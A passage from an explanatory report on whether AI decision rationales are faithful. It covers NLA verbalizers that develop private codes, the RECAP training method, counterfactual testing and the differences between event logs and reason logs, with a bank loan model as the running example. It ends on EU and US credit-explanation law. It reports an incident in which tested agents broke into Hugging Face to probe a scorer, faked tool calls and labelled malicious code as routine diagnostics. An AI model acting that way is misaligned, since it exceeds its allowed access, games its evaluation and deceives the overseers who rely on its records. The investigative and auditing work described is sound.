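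The 2% is a lower bound. When Dingeto used a similar method to look for a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. The audit can't show that the other 98% of claims were false, because a true claim may be too minor to affect the reconstruction. Denamganaï's test has a related weakness because it assumes the NLA's original explanation is true. If the trademark in that explanation was already made up, there would be no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it over the copyright.

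Even with these reservations, both results are a problem for a layer that prints a reconstruction score beside each entry as a sign of reliability. The score would be about as high for "refused because of missed payments" as for "refused because of low income". A higher score also doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, reconstructions improved while explanations got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem.

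#### Words that work as a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so English words could take on meanings that only the two of them share. Dingeto tested for this in a small artificial setting where the correct description of every activation was known. A small model learned stories built from a template, such as one where Mia carries a compass in a forest. The verbalizer's description put Mia at a market with a mirror. Both details were false, but changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor had learned to rely on the wrong words.

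Such codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, it relied much less on the coded words but still relied on the true claims. A log written in such a code would look like plain English and could receive a high score, but a loan officer would misunderstand it.

Nobody has found codes like these in the larger NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that rewording had just as little effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that a code would probably emerge with enough training, so developers would need to repeat these checks after any further training.

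### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward without grounding more of its claims. The remedy that worked was to train the target model instead. The method, RECAP, requires developers to choose in advance what the activations should reveal, such as which of 64 words appeared recently in the text. During training, simple classifiers try to read these facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep the facts where the classifiers can find them. Training minimises

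ordinary language error + w · classifier error

where w sets how much readability counts. The classifiers must predict facts about the text itself, so the model can't satisfy them by agreeing on a code with a verbalizer.

On the template stories, new verbalizers trained on the changed model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. Dingeto then tried the method on Pythia-160M, a real language model with 160 million parameters. The verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model.

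A simple classifier, trained afterwards to check those statements, did better. Given one true and one false statement, it rated the true one higher about 96% of the time on the RECAP model, compared with 82% on the ordinary model. When Dingeto replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing those that harmed the reconstruction score least, the classifier still told true from false 95% of the time on the RECAP model but did no better than chance on the ordinary model. So with RECAP, a layer could use the verbalizer to write entries and an independent classifier to check them.

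The evidence comes from very small models. Pythia-160M is about one-fiftieth the size of Qwen3-8B, and commercial models are probably far larger than either. Adding RECAP to a finished model requires further training. Most of the benefit vanished within 250 steps of ordinary training, so developers would have to keep using RECAP whenever they updated the model. RECAP also gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list. For example, a bank that listed income and postcode would be no better able to discover that its model was refusing applications sent after midnight.

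RECAP also doesn't show whether the model uses the facts it stores. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### From what the activation contains to what caused the action

Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, about the activation, and about the whole computation. A log can easily confuse them, because sentences about all three look alike. For the loan model they might read:

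| Log entry | What it describes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicant lives in a poor district." | The input | Read the application |
| "The model is representing the district as poor." | The activation | Use an independent classifier on the activation |
| "The model refused because the district is poor." | The cause of the action | Change the postcode and run the model again |

The first two entries could be true of every applicant from that district, including those the model approves. A language model represents many things about its input that have no effect on what it does next, and an NLA learns to describe whatever helps rebuild the activation. The NLA's training does not compare what the model did with what it would have done otherwise.

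*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether verbalizers help to identify causes. The researchers collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

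A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. It received either the conversation alone or the conversation plus a tool for reading the activations. Edits counted as having an effect if they had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if they had changed it by at most 15. Neither NLAs nor activation oracles improved the predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but they misled the predictor often enough to cancel the benefit.

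The NLA's explanations almost always mentioned both the feature that the researchers had edited and the behaviour it affected. But a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect. A rationale layer based on these explanations would thus list factors and leave the reader to guess which of them mattered. The loan officer would probably guess income rather than postcode, as they would with any other plausible log.

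This result is compatible with the NLA's success in the auditing test. The auditor was looking for an aim that the model concealed, so even just learning that the model represented the aim was helpful. Karvonen and colleagues studied causes that were already visible in the prompt, and the open question was whether those causes affected the model's behavior.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They planted misleading marks beside wrong answers and checked whether NLA explanations showed which of Qwen's errors the marks had caused. Performance improved early in training, then plateaued, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. If so, a better verbalizer won't solve the problem.

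Training on the results of experiments looks more promising. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on hint tests not used in training. This extends the earlier finding that a copy of a model can learn to predict the effect of a hint. However, training the models to explain their behaviour in open-ended prose gave mixed results.

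Researchers can also use an NLA to test causes directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a note in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA's explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and, as with the rabbit, used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. Because the edit added no odd numbers to the text, this is stronger evidence than the rhyme example that the explanation had identified a cause. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

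A rationale layer could run this kind of test on the entries that matter most. If an entry for a refused loan mentions the postcode, an engineer can edit that part of the explanation and see whether the model still refuses the loan. But it is simpler to change the postcode on the application itself and rerun the model, and this works even if the reconstructor is inaccurate. If the model still refuses the loan, the postcode alone did not decide the outcome, though the entry may have described the activation correctly.

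## Logs of reasons in deployed systems

Researchers can change a postcode and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes, but someone investigating a decision months later may have only the log, because the developer has updated the model or the owner does not allow reruns. What they can prove then depends on the kind of record they have.

An event log records a system's inputs, tool calls (requests to other software) and outputs, along with their times. A reason log records statements about why the system acted. Organisations often store both kinds of record in the same entry, where they look equally official. The entry below is an invented example from a language-model agent that handles the bank's loan applications.

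| Field | Entry | Can someone check it without relying on the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 | Yes, against the credit bureau's clock |
| Model version | Loan agent 12 | Partly, against the bank's record of updates |
| Input | Application 4471 | Yes, against the applicant's copy |
| Tool call | Requested credit file for application 4471 | Yes, against the bureau's record of requests |
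| Tool output | One missed payment | Yes, against the bureau's file |
| Action | Refused, letter sent | Yes, against the letter |
| Reason | "Income too low for the repayments" | The income, yes; whether it caused the refusal, no |
| Hash | 9f3a… | Yes, by recalculating it |

For most of these fields, another person or machine kept a record of the same event, but nobody else has a record of the reason. The entry establishes that the model wrote the stated reason at about this time, but not that the reason is true.

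The hash makes the log tamper-evident. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ + hashₙ₋₁)

Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so a careful operator regularly gives the latest one to an outside party. An auditor can then be confident that nobody has altered the earlier entries since that hash was shared. But the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether a reason was true when the model wrote it, or whether the software failed to log an event.

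### From flight recorders to agent audit trails

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that every robot should carry a black box in the aviation sense, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal data so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In 2022, Winfield and other colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which covers sensors, actuators (the parts that move the robot) and control decisions.

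If a robot follows a short list of rules, this record is enough to recover its reasons, because an investigator can apply the rules to the recorded readings and see which one led to the action. If a neural network controls the robot, the record contains the inputs and the decision but not how the network got from one to the other. An engineer with the exact inputs and the same version of the network can still replay the moment with one reading changed, and so test a possible reason later, even if nobody logged one at the time.

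*Monitoring Scene Understanders with Conceptual Primitive Decomposition and Commonsense Knowledge* (Gilpin, Macbeth and Florentine, 2018) describes a monitor that produces reasons. It checks the output of a machine's vision system, such as a description of a mailbox crossing the street. The monitor breaks the description down into basic acts, such as moving, and looks up common-sense facts about the things involved. In this example, it labels the perception unreasonable and gives the reason that a mailbox cannot move by itself.

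That reason is faithful to the monitor's verdict, because the monitor reached the verdict by those steps, but it does not explain why the vision network detected a mailbox. If engineers built a car to brake whenever the monitor flagged a detection, the log would contain the true reason for braking but not the cause of the original error. The bank could similarly add a fixed rule that blocks any loan whose repayments exceed 40% of income. "Blocked by the 40% rule" would then be a faithful entry, but it would not explain the model's own rejections.

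Audit trails for AI agents are mostly event logs, though they are intended to record reasons too. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a reusable "action audit trail" designed to record what happened and "why the agent decided to act", including the chain of reasoning. But the sample code stores only the time, the session, the function name, whether the entry precedes the call or reports an error, and any error details. The logging code runs when the agent calls a function, and the call doesn't contain a reason unless the developer adds one.

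Developers can log a model's reasons by giving each tool call a justification field that the model has to fill in. The field should come first, because a justification written after the model has chosen the tool and the other details of the call is post hoc. Like any chain of thought, a justification that comes first still may not influence the choice.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents from a much fuller trace, which includes the user's request, the prompt the model received, every tool call and response, changes in the environment, and plans or reasoning "when available". Because it runs the agents in simulated environments, it can compare tool outputs and retrieved memories with known correct values. The reason behind an action has no known correct value, so an AI judge rates whether the plan is logical and efficient. In another test, a model that has complied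 with a harmful request has to justify itself, and the justification is scored for quality. Both scores reward plausible reasoning, whether or not it led to the action.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing AI agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces". The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Bengio and colleagues also ask the organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs and make tampering evident.

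The last item in those traces is hard to log because it is a causal claim. Software can record that an agent retrieved a document, but a log can only contain an estimate of the document's influence on the decision. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge later in the report that reasoning traces are not always faithful, but in their practical guidance on logging and explanation they do not ask developers to test whether the recorded reasoning led to the action.

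### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on a message board the agents were not supposed to have.

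#### What the records established

The investigators could establish the main events with some confidence. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the authors. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely author of six more. The victim, Hugging Face, describes its own log of more than 17,000 attacker actions in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), so two organisations held separate evidence of the attack.

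The event log had gaps, even at one of the world's leading AI companies. Some activity was missing, and the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, with a median error of 12 seconds in a test and a largest error of about nine hours.

Some of the recorded actions were also false. Agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. Tamper-proof storage would not have prevented this, because the record was already false when it entered the log.

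The agents wanted to fake their actions because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators searched the transcripts for signs that agents had also tried to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have worried about their chains of thought because OpenAI has a policy of trying not to train on them. In this incident, the agents may therefore have deliberately tampered with their reasoning less than with the record of their actions.

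#### Why the agents did it

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face, which believed, based on recorded actions, that the agent was trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system tag every motive expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

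| Motive expressed in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The primary motive was the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. Hugging Face's guess was therefore reasonable, but it missed what was probably the more important aim.

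The best support for METR's conclusion is the agents' behaviour. They had already found a way to generate the correct answers to their tasks, so they had little need to steal them, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers, and some sacrificed their own tasks in experiments that could reveal more about the scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check on the transcripts, and the agents could have passed simply by submitting the answers. Their behaviour makes little sense without the mistaken belief they wrote down in their reasoning.

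The motives of individual agents are less certain. Some agents that gave up their own tasks described this as altruistic, and the sacrifice seems to confirm it. But one of them wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it may have thought it had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which could have led to the same behavior without any concern for others.

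Hugging Face's log also contained some evidence of restraint. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it had marked every destructive command to the cloud service as a simulation. This fits a transcript in which an agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. But one agent's reasoning cannot explain all of those commands, and an agent trying to keep its access or stay unnoticed might have done the same.

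#### A false justification

One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". ("CI" means the automated testing of code changes.) The description worked much like a justification field, and the agent used it to state a false purpose. An audit trail that kept only the description would have recorded a routine test. The investigators recognised the deception because they could compare the description with the code.

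Wijk and colleagues nearly missed this episode. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of them. This meant that the agents' reasons often reached the investigators through a second black-box model. Its summary of this episode did not clearly state that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They often found that it adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

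#### What remained inference

The investigators also could not run a counterfactual test on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The test could have involved telling new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and checking whether they still tried to break into Hugging Face. Without this test, METR's account of the motive is a well-supported inference.

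A correct account of the agents' aims would still not explain why they pursued them in this way. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An agent might correctly write that it wanted information about the scorer but be unable to report this influence. METR's investigation did not cover the role of training, but The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That requires records of training as well as logs of what the agents did and wrote.

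OpenAI's timeline of the incident shows logged events beside extracts labelled "Chain of thought", so readers can tell the two kinds of record apart. OpenAI also plans more monitoring of chains of thought. That would probably have helped in this incident, since many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, but it may help less if chains of thought keep getting harder to monitor.

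### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logging events and explaining decisions. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". These logs are meant for identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. The article does not require a reason for each decision, so a bank could comply with it by logging only the relevant events. Logging a rationale for every decision, faithful or not, would not make up for missing events.

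Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". On an ordinary reading, a bank that answered "income too low" would not satisfy this if the model had ignored income. But Article 86 does not specify how the bank must establish what the main elements were. A bank that bought the system could pass on a false rationale in good faith, and the applicant would have no easy way to find out.

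These rules were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the logging rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it probably depends on the same dates.

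EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result.

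An unfaithful rationale would fail that standard, and the Court's suggestion is essentially a counterfactual test. The bank in the loan example would have to tell the applicant that a different postcode would have led to approval, since a higher income would have changed nothing. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose, so someone independent can examine more than the rationale. The right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but the Court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

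In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which comes close to requiring faithfulness. A lender that gave "income too low" as a reason would clearly break this rule if its network did not use income, even if the reason sounded plausible.

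The commentary was written with scorecards in mind, which add up points for each factor. It allows a lender to find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

shortfallᵢ = average points for factor i − applicant's points for factor i

Suppose the averages are 25 points for payment history and 20 for length of employment, and an applicant gets 10 and 18. The shortfalls are 15 and 2, so payment history is the main reason. The lender can average over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. The reasons are faithful to the scorecard because they come from the same points that produced the decision.

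A neural network doesn't award points, so the lender needs another method, such as SHAP, to find the reasons. The conditional version of SHAP can identify income as a reason for a decision that depended only on postcode, so a lender could use a well-known method in good faith and still send out an inaccurate reason. Regulation B excuses some mechanical, electronic and clerical errors, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender that had never tested its rationale layer would probably struggle to show that it had such procedures.

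The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that the complexity of an algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if the agency withdrew the circular. The duty is hard to enforce, because an applicant who reads "income too low" has no reason to suspect that their postcode affected the decision. A regulator that accepted the lender's choice of explaining model could also be misled by fairwashing. To avoid this, it would need to put altered applications through the lender's system and compare the decisions.
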